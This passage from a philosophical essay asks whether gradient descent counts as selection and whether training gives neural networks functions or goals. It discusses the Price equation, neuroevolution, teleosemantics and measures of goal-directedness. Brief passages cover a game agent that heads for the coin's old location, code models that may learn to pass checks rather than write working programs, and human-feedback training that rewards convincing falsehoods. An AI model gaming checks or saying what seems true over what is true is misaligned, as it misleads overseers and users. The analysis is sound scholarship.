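Fitness here is relative, with an average of 1. The first term, the covariance of fitness with the trait, measures how far the trait's average shifts because some types become more common than others. The second term, where E stands for the average, measures changes in the trait values themselves, for example between parents and offspring.

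The first term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. In the example above, that is about V × 6 when V is small. With several traits, a table of variances and covariances replaces the single variance, and biologists call the result the Lande equation. Frank then lets the population shrink toward a point. The slopes become ordinary gradients, and some other way of scaling the step replaces the table. In plain gradient descent, this is the learning rate.

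Frank therefore concludes that natural selection and gradient descent have the same mathematical structure. The conclusion is correct, but it is too general to show that gradient descent is selection. The same structure covers Newton's method for finding the top or bottom of a curve, Bayesian updating of probabilities, and the Kalman filters that engineers use to track changing systems. No solutions reproduce when someone applies Newton's method to a curve. Frank acknowledges this generality and presents the law as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis.

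The derivation also has to do without a population. If the Price equation is applied literally to a population of one, there is no variation, so the first term is zero. The entire change made by gradient descent then falls into the second term, which Frank calls bias and keeps separate from the effect of some types outgrowing others. Frank moves the change into the first term by treating the covariances as a measure of distance, which can come from a population or from something else, such as an engineer's choice. This is legitimate mathematics, but it keeps the arithmetic of selection without the competition that Lewontin's conditions are about.

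### Blind mutation in a single network

Another result bears more directly on whether variation has to be blind. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a very simple evolutionary method that trains one network without calculating any gradients:

1. Add a small random number to every weight.
2. Calculate the loss of the mutated network.
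3. If the loss has not risen, keep the mutation. If it has risen by an amount d, keep the mutation with probability exp(−βd), and otherwise return to the old weights.
4. Repeat.

The number β sets how strictly the method rejects harmful mutations. Whitelam and colleagues proved that, for very small mutations, the weights follow gradient descent plus random noise. Averaging over many runs cancels the noise and leaves plain gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the mutations. In the strictest version, which never accepts a higher loss, the method instead matches a form of gradient descent that divides the gradient by its length, so steps are the same size on steep and gentle slopes.

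They tested the strict version on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, trained to reproduce a sine wave. The weights from separate evolutionary runs fell on either side of the values gradient descent produced, and their average over 100 runs nearly matched those values.

Most of the movement from individual mutations cancels out in the average. In the one-weight example, suppose β is 1 and a typical mutation has size 0.01. Starting from 0, the average movement per trial is only 0.0003 toward the target, while any one accepted mutation shifts the weight by about 0.01 in either direction. Gradient descent makes the average movement directly. When Whitelam and colleagues ran a less strict version, individual runs did not look much like the path of gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs did.

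The correspondence weakens the objection that gradient descent cannot be selection because its changes are directed. Blind trials, each followed by a test, can lead on average to the same weights as calculated changes. Someone who calls the weights from the first method a program but not those from the second must therefore base the distinction on the weights' history alone, because the weights do the same thing. That position is consistent, since history is what matters on the strict reading of Mayr's definition.

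It is doubtful whether even the mutation method meets Lewontin's conditions. It uses one network that never reproduces, and Whitelam and colleagues stress that it needs no population. But at every step it compares two actual sets of weights, the old and the mutated, and discards one. Gradient descent makes no such comparison. It follows the slope, which estimates how well every slightly different network would do, but nobody builds or tests those networks. One could say that it therefore lacks the actual rivals that selection needs.

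The match also breaks down in the cases that most resemble evolution in nature. With larger mutations, the method can still learn, but it no longer follows gradient descent. According to Whitelam and colleagues, methods that mutate a network's structure or use a population of networks that exchange information do not correspond to simple gradient descent either.

### Arthur's case for selection without a population

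Arthur argues that selection never needed a population. The argument is mainly about biological cases such as Pando, a grove of genetically identical aspen trunks that share one root system, but it extends to neural networks. Arthur proposes a broader category, cumulative selection, of which natural selection is one kind. A system undergoes it under three conditions:

- The system's features vary randomly over time.
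- Some states of the system last longer than others.
- A state tends to last about as long as the states shortly before it.

The third condition, which Arthur calls memory, ensures that later changes build on earlier ones. A system that meets all three will tend to end up in long-lasting states, because it quickly leaves the others.

A combination lock with 23 letter wheels shows how much faster a search can be when it keeps partial successes. The target is "METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL", an example that goes back to the biologist Richard Dawkins. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to reach it. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, even a cautious estimate is about ten minutes. This works with a single lock that has no offspring. Arthur excludes from the category a series of ever finer sieves, which sort beads by size but produce no new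 variation to build on.

Arthur then applies the conditions to stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of training. Each step uses a random batch of examples, which makes the weights vary. Weights far from the optimum have large gradients and change quickly, while weights near it have small gradients and last longer. The learning rate is small, so each state resembles the one before. Arthur concludes that stochastic gradient descent performs cumulative selection on the weights, but offers the example mostly to stimulate ideas.

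Full-batch gradient descent does not meet the first condition. It uses all the training data at every step instead of random batches, so two runs from the same starting weights follow exactly the same path. On Arthur's definition it is not cumulative selection, because nothing varies at random, yet it still trains networks. The gradient descent runs that Whitelam and colleagues used for comparison had no randomness after the starting weights, and their loss fell, as it did in the one-weight example.

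Developers of large models do use random batches, but this randomness has a different role from the one it has in evolution. The method of Whitelam and colleagues can't change the weights without mutations, whereas gradient descent still improves them without random batches, because the improvement comes from the gradient and not from sorting random changes. Frank notes that noise from the batches can help training escape from poor solutions. When the noise is large compared with the gradient, the weights wander over a range of nearby settings, which Frank compares to a population spread out over time. Some phases of training may therefore resemble selection more than others.

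The second condition is a bigger problem, because a small gradient shows only that the loss is flat at that point. Suppose a network has one weight, w, which multiplies the input, and the network replaces any negative result with zero. Its only training example has input 2 and correct output 6. At w = 1 the output is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope is steep, so training changes the weight. At w = −1 the output is 0 and the loss is 36, but a small change in w leaves the output at 0, so the slope is zero and the weight never moves. Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature value that makes a state last longer. By that definition, w = −1 is a perfect adaptation, even though the network gets its only training example wrong.

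Even away from such dead spots, how long a weight keeps its value may be weak evidence of how good that value is. Adam, a widely used training method, divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. If one weight has a steady gradient of 6 and another a steady gradient of 0.06, Adam moves both at nearly the same speed. Engineers also often lower the learning rate toward the end of training, which makes all weights keep their values longer, whether those values are good or bad.

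Arthur could accept all this, since cumulative selection favours what lasts rather than what performs best. Another of the paper's examples is a model planet whose only plants are black daisies. They absorb sunlight and warm the planet past their ideal temperature, until the heat limits their growth. The temperature then stays steady, and Arthur counts this as cumulative selection too. But the shaping test requires that the value of reaching an end point has shaped the program. For a trained network, the natural measure of that value is the loss or the reward, and how long the weights stay still is at best a rough substitute.

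### Do breeders also direct variation?

Arthur anticipates the objection that the gradient biases the changes to the weights, and answers with the example of domestication. Breeders control the variation in the next generation of animals, yet selective breeding still satisfies Lewontin's conditions, even if nobody would call it natural selection.

The comparison does show that selection can be purposeful. A sheepdog's tendency to herd is partly the result of shepherds' choices, and it would be odd to deny on those grounds that selection produced it. But breeders bias variation by choosing which animals become parents, not by making useful mutations more likely in those animals. They also work with a real population, in which some dogs have puppies and others do not. Domestication therefore has both of the features that gradient descent lacks. A closer parallel to gradient descent would be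 a geneticist who had a single dog, calculated which change to each gene would improve its herding, and rewrote all the genes slightly every day, which most people would probably call engineering.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also call training a form of artificial selection, but their interest is in teleosemantics, the theory that what a mental state represents depends on the function of the system that produces it. On the usual version, that function comes from natural selection. They argue that a particular arrangement of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss, much as a biological trait gets its function from what evolution selected it for.

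Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that training adjusts weights in the direction of lower loss instead of changing them at random, and call this the crucial disanalogy with natural selection. They judge it irrelevant to their question because in both cases an optimization process makes clear what the goal is and what counts as normal or abnormal pursuit of it. This is a reasonable argument that training can give weights a function, but a weaker argument that training is selection, since it does not address the lack of a population. They also write that arrangements of weights that reduce error are more likely to be retained. In the one-weight example, however, the value 0.6 reduces the loss, and the next step replaces it with 1.08 instead of retaining it.

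### Garson's requirement of a population

Many philosophers hold that a trait's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for. The function of zebra stripes, for instance, may be to deter biting flies. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), the philosopher Justin Garson extends this view to things that do not reproduce. On his theory, a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that made it spread or last better than the alternatives in the same population.

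The main example is competition between synapses, the connections between neurons. In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel covered one eye of newborn kittens. Over the following months, most neurons in the visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye. Kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept many neurons that could respond to either, which suggested that lack of use alone had not caused the loss. The researchers inferred that active synapses had displaced inactive ones. Synapses do not reproduce, but on Garson's view the surviving synapses acquire a new function, which is to do whatever caused the brain to keep them.

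Garson insists on a population in order to exclude cases such as rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones, but hardness is not their function, because one rock's survival normally makes no difference to another's. Members of a population must affect each other's chances, and ideally each affects most of the others. Garson also excludes learning by Hebb's rule alone, which strengthens a connection when one neuron frequently activates another. All the connections could grow stronger together, so they don't compete and no new function arises.

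Under gradient descent, individual weights look more like connections that follow Hebb's rule than like competing synapses. The slope for one weight does depend on the values of the others, but all of them can grow in the same step, and none has to shrink for another to grow. If weights are the candidates, Garson's condition is not met. (The theory is about biological functions, and Garson does not claim that it covers artefacts, so failing it doesn't show that weights lack functions of every kind.)

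Mechanisms inside a network may still compete at a larger scale. In the modular addition experiments of Nanda and colleagues, the network lost most of its memorized material after it had formed a general method. Weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero, may be the reason. Frank explains that weights that do little to improve performance then end up close to zero. Once the general method gave the right answers, the memorized material contributed little, so weight decay could remove it. If that explanation is right, one mechanism disappeared because another had succeeded, which is close to what happened to the kittens' synapses.

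Reinforcement learning fits Garson's theory better still. Garson accepts that trial-and-error learning creates functions. An animal might run, jump or pull a lever, and if only the lever brings food, it comes to pull the lever more often than it runs or jumps. A language model in reinforcement learning likewise produces various outputs, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. The outputs compete because their probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of one lowers the combined probability of the others. The model has also actually produced these competing outputs, and a scoring procedure has compared their results.

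In pretraining, the candidates for the next piece of text also compete for probability, but the network does not try them out. The training text supplies the right answer regardless of what the network would have chosen. So there is a good case that reinforcement learning involves selection among a model's *outputs*, and that gradient descent records the result in the weights. The case for pretraining is much weaker, apart from any competition between mechanisms inside the network.

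### Learning as an alternative to selection

All these arguments rest on the assumption that training must be selection if it is to do what selection does for organisms, but some philosophers do not assume this. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes the idea that a thing's origins can set standards by which its activity succeeds or fails. A glacier interacts with its surroundings, but there is nothing it is supposed to do. The origins that set such standards are "histories of learning or selection", and Butlin cites Nicholas Shea among the philosophers who have used this idea to explain representation. On this approach, learning from feedback can give a system functions, so there is no need to show that the learning involves selection within a population.

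Butlin applies the idea to AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet received an image and assigned a probability to each category, and gradient descent then adjusted its weights to make the correct label more probable. If some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas, combinations of weights that lead from this pattern to the answer "panda" will tend to survive further training because of that correlation. Butlin calls this learning because the system changes systematically in response to feedback and performs better as a result.

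This seems the most accurate description of gradient descent. It requires neither random variation nor competing versions, and it applies to full-batch training as well as to training on random batches. As in selection, the results of earlier versions affect later ones, which is the feature that makes selection relevant to Mayr's criterion. A network can therefore pass the shaping test, as worded, without having undergone selection, provided the feedback measured success at reaching an end point.

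The strict reading of Mayr is harder to satisfy. Mayr accepted that an animal's program can include information it has learned, as when a gosling learns which object to follow. But natural selection produced the gosling's capacity to learn, so even the learned part of its program comes indirectly from selection. People designed gradient descent, and the only natural selection behind it is the selection that produced those people. Anyone who requires a teleonomic program to be a direct product of natural selection should conclude that trained weights don't qualify, however closely the arithmetic of training matches that of evolution.

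## What ends does training give a network, and are they its own?

Feedback can shape a thing without giving it a goal. Natural selection shaped the heart, which can pump blood well or badly, but nobody thinks a heart is pursuing a goal. A salmon swimming upstream at least seems to be. Mayr made a similar distinction when he described adapted features of the body as "executive organs" for teleonomic programs. Even if gradient descent does for networks roughly what selection does for organisms, a trained network could still be more like the heart than the salmon.

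### Functions and goals

Butlin offers an account of which histories lead to which result. A process of selection or learning sets standards of success if it has five elements:

- an entity with features that the process preserves or modifies
- an environment
- inputs from the environment to the entity
- outputs that affect the environment, where the entity's features determine which output follows which input
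- feedback from the environment, which determines which features stay and which change

In natural selection, the entity is a population, its features are the traits of organisms, and the feedback is how many offspring those organisms leave. In the training of the image classifier AlexNet, the entity is the network, its features are combinations of weights, and the feedback is the correct label for each picture. In both cases, a feature that the process stabilizes has the *function* of doing whatever led the process to keep it.

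Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. A leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but that is not the leak's function. Butlin therefore follows Nicholas Shea in holding that only certain processes give rise to functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. These processes can build complex adaptations and enable systems to bring about results reliably. Butlin adds that the capacity to learn always comes from natural selection or design, so it has a function itself.

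On Butlin's account, having a *goal* takes more than having a function. Parts of a system can have functions, but goals belong to whole systems that interact with an environment over an episode, such as one game. The learning process must also respond to *instrumental value*, the contribution an output makes to later success. It must be influenced by how outputs change later inputs, and it must favour outputs that lead to more reward over the whole episode.

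### A classifier and a game player

Butlin reached this condition through the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that action requires learning. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. A state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when that state occurs, partly because of the correlation. For Dretske, that makes the pecking an action.

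AlexNet satisfies the same conditions when it learns to answer "panda", yet it does not seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin attributes the difference to two features of its *supervised* training. The feedback specifies the correct answer for each picture, and the network's answer does not affect which picture comes next, so AlexNet could not learn to give one answer now to get an easier picture later.

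DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games, had a different kind of training. Its input was the picture on the screen, its outputs were the moves available to a human player, and its reward was the change in the score. Nobody told it the correct move. A move may add nothing to the score and still be the only way to reach a part of the game where the points are, so DQN had to estimate how much reward would eventually follow from each move. It corrected its estimates using this error:

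error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the total reward that will follow from action a in situation s. R is the immediate reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count less.

Suppose a game begins with a choice of two doors. The left door gives 1 point and ends the game. The right door gives no points but leads to a room with a lever, and pulling the lever gives 10 points and ends the game. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half the error. The first time the system goes right, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so nothing changes. It then happens to pull the lever, and the estimate for pulling it rises from 0 to 5. The second time it goes right, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for going right rises to 2.25.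 The left door is worth only 1 point, so the system now ranks the right door higher, even though going through it gives no points.

The system goes right because of what going right leads to, and Butlin thinks that when we explain behaviour this way, we attribute a goal to the whole system. Such an explanation does not require the system to predict what will happen next. In Monte Carlo control, for example, a system plays many complete games, records how much reward followed each action, and then favours the actions with the highest average reward. It does not record which situation leads to which, but Butlin counts it as having a goal because the consequences of its actions shaped what it does.

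A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best does not generally qualify, because pulling one lever does not change the choices that come next. A robot programmed to take an efficient route through a maze does not qualify either, because it did not learn the route.

Butlin uses "goal" in a thin sense, as a standard for judging a system's outputs by whether they contribute to greater reward. Butlin says this is different from what it takes for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed rather than habitual. DQN can therefore have a goal in Butlin's sense even if nothing inside it represents a high score.

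### A copy without a goal

Suppose someone records the move that a trained DQN makes on each screen and trains a second network, by supervised learning, to make the same moves. If the training works perfectly, the two networks play identically. Butlin holds that only the original has a goal. The copy's training penalized moves that differed from the recorded ones, whether or not they led to points. The value of the moves helps explain where the recordings came from, but the copy's own learning was not sensitive to that value.

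On Butlin's account, DQN keeps its goal even after engineers freeze its weights, because its moves still result from the right kind of learning. The copy lacks a goal because its moves have no such history, not because it has stopped learning. Butlin accepts that history matters even in the thought experiment where a perfect replica of a living adult forms by chance in a swamp, so the replica would not be an agent at first.

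One argument for this view is that it explains the difference between AlexNet and DQN. Neither does much reasoning before it responds, so an account based only on what happens at the moment of output has trouble separating them. But the view fits badly with the lenient reading of Mayr. Suppose the copy's training produced the same weights as the original's. On the lenient reading only the program counts, so either both networks are teleonomic or neither is. On Butlin's account only one of them has a goal, and examining the weights would not show which.

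The example is realistic, since developers often train a small language model on the outputs of a larger one. Whether the small model learned from rewards or from recordings matters little for predicting what it will do, provided it behaves the same way. Butlin's account is more useful for identifying the standard that a given kind of training applies to a network's outputs.

### Language models after 2022

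In 2022 Butlin judged that language models trained only on prediction, such as GPT-3, were not agents. During pretraining, the network's predictions do not affect which text it sees next, so it cannot learn to exploit the effects of its outputs. When people use the model to write, its output does become part of its input. Looking ahead would then be useful, but training never favoured words for what they made possible later. In Butlin's view, even a model that considered possible continuations would not be an agent if it did so only to predict the next word better.

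A pretrained model is in much the same position as the copy of DQN. The people who wrote its training text often had aims, and the model learned to match what they wrote. Butlin did describe how a language model could become an agent. A chatbot that could predict how a user would respond might also evaluate the possible conversations and choose its words accordingly.

Since then, developers have changed how they train language models and what they use them for. In a recent blog post, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière note that the models are now more often part of systems that use tools. Developers also train leading models by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. To repair a faulty program, for example, a model may open several files, change one, run the program, read the error message and try again. Automatic checks score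 the result at the end.

Training of this kind appears to meet Butlin's conditions. Each command affects the model's next input, and the score depends on the whole sequence. Opening the right file early does not raise the score by itself, but training makes it more likely if the attempts that include it score better. This is close to Monte Carlo control, which Butlin accepts as sufficient. So the 2022 verdict does not apply to these models, at least on the kinds of task they were trained on in this way.

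Reinforcement learning on single replies is a harder case. If every word counts as an output, the early words of a reply change the input for the later ones, and the reward covers the whole sequence. If the complete reply counts as one output, the problem looks more like choosing which slot machine to play. Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs of a translation system, which suggests counting the complete reply as one output. Long tasks with tools avoid this difficulty because new inputs arrive from outside the model.

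Reinforcement learning also modifies weights that pretraining has already shaped. Butlin says that a system like DQN becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does. By the same reasoning, one language model could be an agent to different degrees in different activities. Pretraining probably explains almost everything the model does when it completes a nursery rhyme, but reinforcement learning may explain much more when it reruns a program to see whether a repair worked.

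### What does the frog snap at?

If training gives a network a function or a goal, it should be possible to say which one. Philosophers have struggled to do this even for frogs. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. In its pond these are mostly flies, which are food, so frogs with this habit ate well and left offspring. Is the mechanism that triggers the snap for detecting flies, food, or small, dark, moving things? The answer determines what counts as a mistake. A frog that snaps at a moving, inedible pellet has made an error if the mechanism is for detecting food, but not if it is for detecting small, dark, moving things.

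The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates two sources of the difficulty. The first is Jerry Fodor's point that if all and only the flies in a frog's surroundings were small, dark and moving, selection for catching flies would equally be selection for catching small, dark, moving things. The second is that a useful trait has a chain of effects. A change in an antelope's haemoglobin might increase its uptake of oxygen, which lets it climb higher, find better grass and become healthier. Each effect helped selection to preserve the change, so each could arguably count as the change's function.

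Ruth Millikan would resolve the indeterminacy by looking at the mechanism that uses the frog's visual signal. That mechanism feeds the frog only when the signal coincides with food, so she concludes that the signal means "frog food". Karen Neander looks instead at what the visual system can respond to. It is not sensitive to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had, so she takes the signal to be about something small, dark and moving. Karl Bergman thinks the indeterminacy is acceptable in a frog, where it is no worse than ordinary vagueness.

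Paul Pietroski imagined a species, the kimu, that were colour-blind until a mutation made some of them see and enjoy red. These kimu climb the nearest hill each morning to look at the red sunrise, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it keeps the kimu away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state that sends them uphill therefore represents the absence of snorf. But if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, these kimu will walk toward it. Pietroski therefore thinks the state represents red, and Neander's theory implies the same.

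### Lowering loss, predicting text or tracking the world

A language model raises the same difficulty. Suppose pretraining strengthens a mechanism in the model that tracks something about the world. This tracking improves the prediction of text, which lowers the loss. The mechanism's function could be to track that feature of the world, to improve prediction, or to lower the loss.

Goldstein and Levinstein tie the function of an arrangement of weights to its role in minimizing the loss. Everything that training preserves has this role, so it does little to distinguish one mechanism from another. By the same standard, the heart, the eye and the liver would all have the function of leaving more offspring. David Papineau proposed that the *specific* function of a trait is the immediate effect it contributes when one analyzes the system into parts, so the heart's specific function is to pump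 blood. In a network, this approach favours descriptions like "detects the end of a quotation" over "lowers the loss".

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish a language model's proximate function, predicting the next piece of text, from its ultimate functions, which it performs through that prediction. They ask whether anything inside a model trained only on text can be about the world. On the theories they draw on, this requires that the model's internal states carry information about the world and that its history give it functions involving the world.

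Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text can supply information about the world, because people's dealings with the world shape what they write. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback to explain how a language model acquires functions. People rank several replies to the same prompt by standards such as truthfulness and harmlessness. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings and use its scores as the reward for the language model. Since the standards include truthfulness, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the language model acquires the function of producing true statements, and fails at this function when it produces a false one.

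More tentatively, they suggest that pretraining alone might be enough in a restricted domain. Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on move records from the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board. They argue that if learning the rules is the most efficient way to predict the records, the model also acquires the function of predicting legal moves.

Neander's theory casts some doubt on this last suggestion. Neander also has to explain why a frog's signal is about an object in front of the frog and not about the light entering its eye. She argues that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object. In pretraining, this order seems to be reversed. Training favours keeping track of the board as a means of predicting the text, and it would favour any other method that predicted the text equally well. If the order of means and ends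 determines the function, pretraining gives a network the function of predicting text, however much the network learns about the world.

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory also argues that the content is about text. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Mallory applies a theory like Millikan's, which looks at what uses the representation, and argues that embeddings both describe the contexts in which words appear and direct what happens next. On this view, the embedding for "dog" describes how the word "dog" is used, not what dogs are like. Mallory also argues that changes to an embedding correspond systematically to changes in what it represents, just as Millikan argued that a change in the angle of a honeybee's dance corresponds to a change in the direction of the nectar.

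Human feedback raises the frog's problem again. When the people ranking replies know the subject, the true replies are also the ones they believe and approve of. When they are mistaken, a convincing falsehood can receive a higher reward than the truth. It is therefore unclear whether training selected for truth, for what seems true, or for approval. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a system can have the function of representing something accurately and still often get it wrong, as a nervous animal does when it takes every rustle for a predator. But here the standard itself is in doubt, because the rankings reward truth only as far as people can recognize it.

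Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects the comparison with the frog. The frog's ancestors were selected by how they fared in the world, where those that snapped at the wrong things went hungry, whereas a language model's training selects for suitable language. People who rank the model's replies apply standards that concern the world, but the model receives only a number attached to a piece of text. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world derives from the people who judge it.

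Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of words like "heavy" and "outside" soon changes, because gravity is weaker and going outside without protection is deadly. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written.

The Mars example proves less than it seems to, because anything shaped by a past environment risks being out of date. Frogs, too, inherit mechanisms suited to the places where their ancestors lived, and a frog in a laboratory may snap at pellets all day. Cojocariu's point about the raters is better, but it applies less well to reinforcement learning with automatic checks. A computer can run a model's program to check whether it crashes, so nobody has to judge how the text reads. Cojocariu could still reply that a crash does the model no harm, whereas hunger harms the frog.

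The same indeterminacy arises with automatic checks. If every program that passed the checks during training also worked properly, the training history does not determine whether the network's end is writing working programs or passing checks. Developers can reduce the ambiguity by adding cases that achieve one end but not the other, such as a program that passes the visible checks but fails hidden ones, and rewarding only the programs that work. They cannot remove it completely, since some possible differences between the two ends will never have come up in training. It therefore seems best to follow Bergman and accept that a network's function can be partly indeterminate, because training rules out many candidate functions but often leaves several.

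### Borrowed purposes

Even if training directs a network toward some end, that end might belong to the engineers who chose the loss or the reward. After criticism, Mayr came to regard artefacts such as loaded dice as "only analogs", but this doesn't settle the question. If the dice don't qualify because they contain no program, the objection doesn't apply to a computer that runs one. If no artefact qualifies because somebody made it, then a program's origin matters, although Mayr called it irrelevant.

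A more direct argument is that artefacts get their purposes from the people who use them. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees because someone wants it at that temperature. A company may use a language model to answer customers' questions and later use the same weights to write advertisements. The model's purpose seems to have changed although its weights have not, which suggests that the purpose came from the company.

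This argument works best for the model as a whole, because engineers did not write the weights one by one and usually have no intentions about any particular neuron. One solution is Millikan's idea that a new item can derive its function from that of the mechanism that produced it. Engineers intend the training procedure to produce a useful network, so the parts it produces could inherit functions from the procedure. In a talk also titled *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory discusses the related debate about how far intentions determine the functions of artefacts.

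The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that a theory would be circular if it explained the mind's most basic meanings by functions that depended on someone's thoughts. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore need the model's functions to come from its history of learning, and not only from its makers' intentions.

A system's end can come from someone else's purposes and still be its own. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd, but herding is still the dog's own end when it runs after a stray sheep. Butlin mentions a similar idea of autonomy, which requires some independence from what a system's designers knew. DQN's engineers chose the reward, but they did not need to know how to win each game, because DQN learned for itself which moves led to reward.

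### Does a system have to keep itself going?

Another difference between a sheepdog and a language model is that the sheepdog has to eat, and *organisational* accounts of purpose treat this difference as decisive. The heart pumps blood that nourishes the lungs and gut, which in turn supply what the heart needs to keep beating. The parts of an organism thus keep one another in existence. On these accounts, a part's purpose is its contribution to maintaining the whole, and only a system that maintains itself in this way has purposes of its own. Gualtiero Piccinini defends a related theory, on which biological functions are regular contributions to an organism's goals, including survival, development and reproduction.

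A language model falls far short of this condition. Its answers neither damage nor repair its weights, and people supply the electricity and replace broken chips. A company may withdraw a model that performs badly, but then the company's decision, not the model's own activity, connects the model's performance to its survival. On the organisational view, a model, like a hammer, has only the purposes people give it.

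Mayr's criterion probably does not require a goal-directed process to help maintain the system that carries it out. Pacific salmon usually die soon after they spawn, so swimming upstream does not keep the individual fish alive, yet it is a standard example of goal-directed behaviour. A defender of the organisational view can answer that the journey maintains the lineage, or that the fish maintained itself until then. But the organisational view is about whether a system has anything to lose, whereas Mayr asked what directs a process toward its end, and a program could direct a system that has nothing to lose.

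### Ends that nobody intended

The idea that a network's ends are all borrowed is harder to defend if training produces ends that nobody wanted. Unexpected *means* are not enough to challenge it. Nobody planned for Othello-GPT to represent the board, but the representation served the prediction task that the researchers had set.

The kimu are a better model. Suppose a breeder had produced them to stay away from the snorf. They would still walk toward a red flag in a crowd of snorf, and their attraction to red would explain this, not the breeder's purpose. Something similar can happen to networks, as when a game-playing agent learns to run to the place where a coin always was in training instead of to the coin.

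The agent in the game still avoids obstacles and reaches a definite place, even though it fails at what its makers intended. One could call this a malfunction, but it differs from that of a broken thermostat, which usually just stops controlling the temperature. The agent's weights explain why it goes to that place, and no person's purpose explains it. In this limited sense, an end can be a network's own even if reaching it doesn't benefit the network.

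## Is an end coded in the weights?

If an agent runs to the same part of a game level every time, its weights direct it there, but they may not contain the destination in any form that someone could identify. Mayr's end-point test requires a program to contain the destination.

### Which process has an end point?

Mayr distinguished having a goal from merely stopping. He thought it misleading to use the word "end" both for the stopping of a rainstorm and for the adult that a fertilized egg develops into. Every process governed by natural law stops sooner or later, so the fact that a calculation finishes doesn't show whether it has a goal.

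A single pass through a network finishes after a fixed number of layers. The network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, puts every position through all 15 of its layers, however obvious the best move is. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at an earlier layer but chose a different move at the last. Finding an answer does not end the pass, so it stops more as a rainstorm does than as a migrating bird does when it arrives.

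A run made up of many passes is a better candidate, because it can end for a reason connected with the task. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent in a game whose software ends the run when the agent reaches a piece of cheese. In one task from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), the model itself decides when to stop. It can measure a block as many times as it likes, getting a slightly different reading each time, before it submits an estimate of the height. Submitting the estimate is close to what Mayr called a "consummatory act". But some weaker models kept measuring only because they had started repeating their last output, so persistence isn't always evidence that a model is pursuing a goal.

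### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Several researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed a run is without looking inside the network. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Its measure is how much better we can predict the system by assuming a particular goal than by guessing at random.

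Their example is a mouse that stands between two squares, one of which has cheese. It goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. A random guesser gives each direction a probability of 0.5, and the logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69. The best prediction that assumes a taste for cheese gives the cheese direction 0.8, and the average logarithm is then −0.50. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as predictable.)

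MacDermott and colleagues also tested agents on a small, windy grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell toward zero as they made the agents' moves more random, and it also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. Reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it, because more kinds of behaviour would get there.

Everitt and colleagues wanted to separate goal-directedness from ability. A model that builds a poor tower may be bad at measuring blocks, or it may be able to measure them well and not bother. Their score is

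goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16 cm. The model gains 1 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 1/2. The estimate of what full use of its abilities would achieve comes from testing each skill separately and simulating the combined result.

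They ran eight models that were available in spring 2025. Most fell short of a full score, especially when they had to gather information, and every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Encouragement in the prompt helped somewhat. The ranking of the models was similar across tasks, which suggests the score captures a fairly general trait. Much stronger models have since replaced these eight, so the scores are out of date. The method also covers only goals stated in the prompt.

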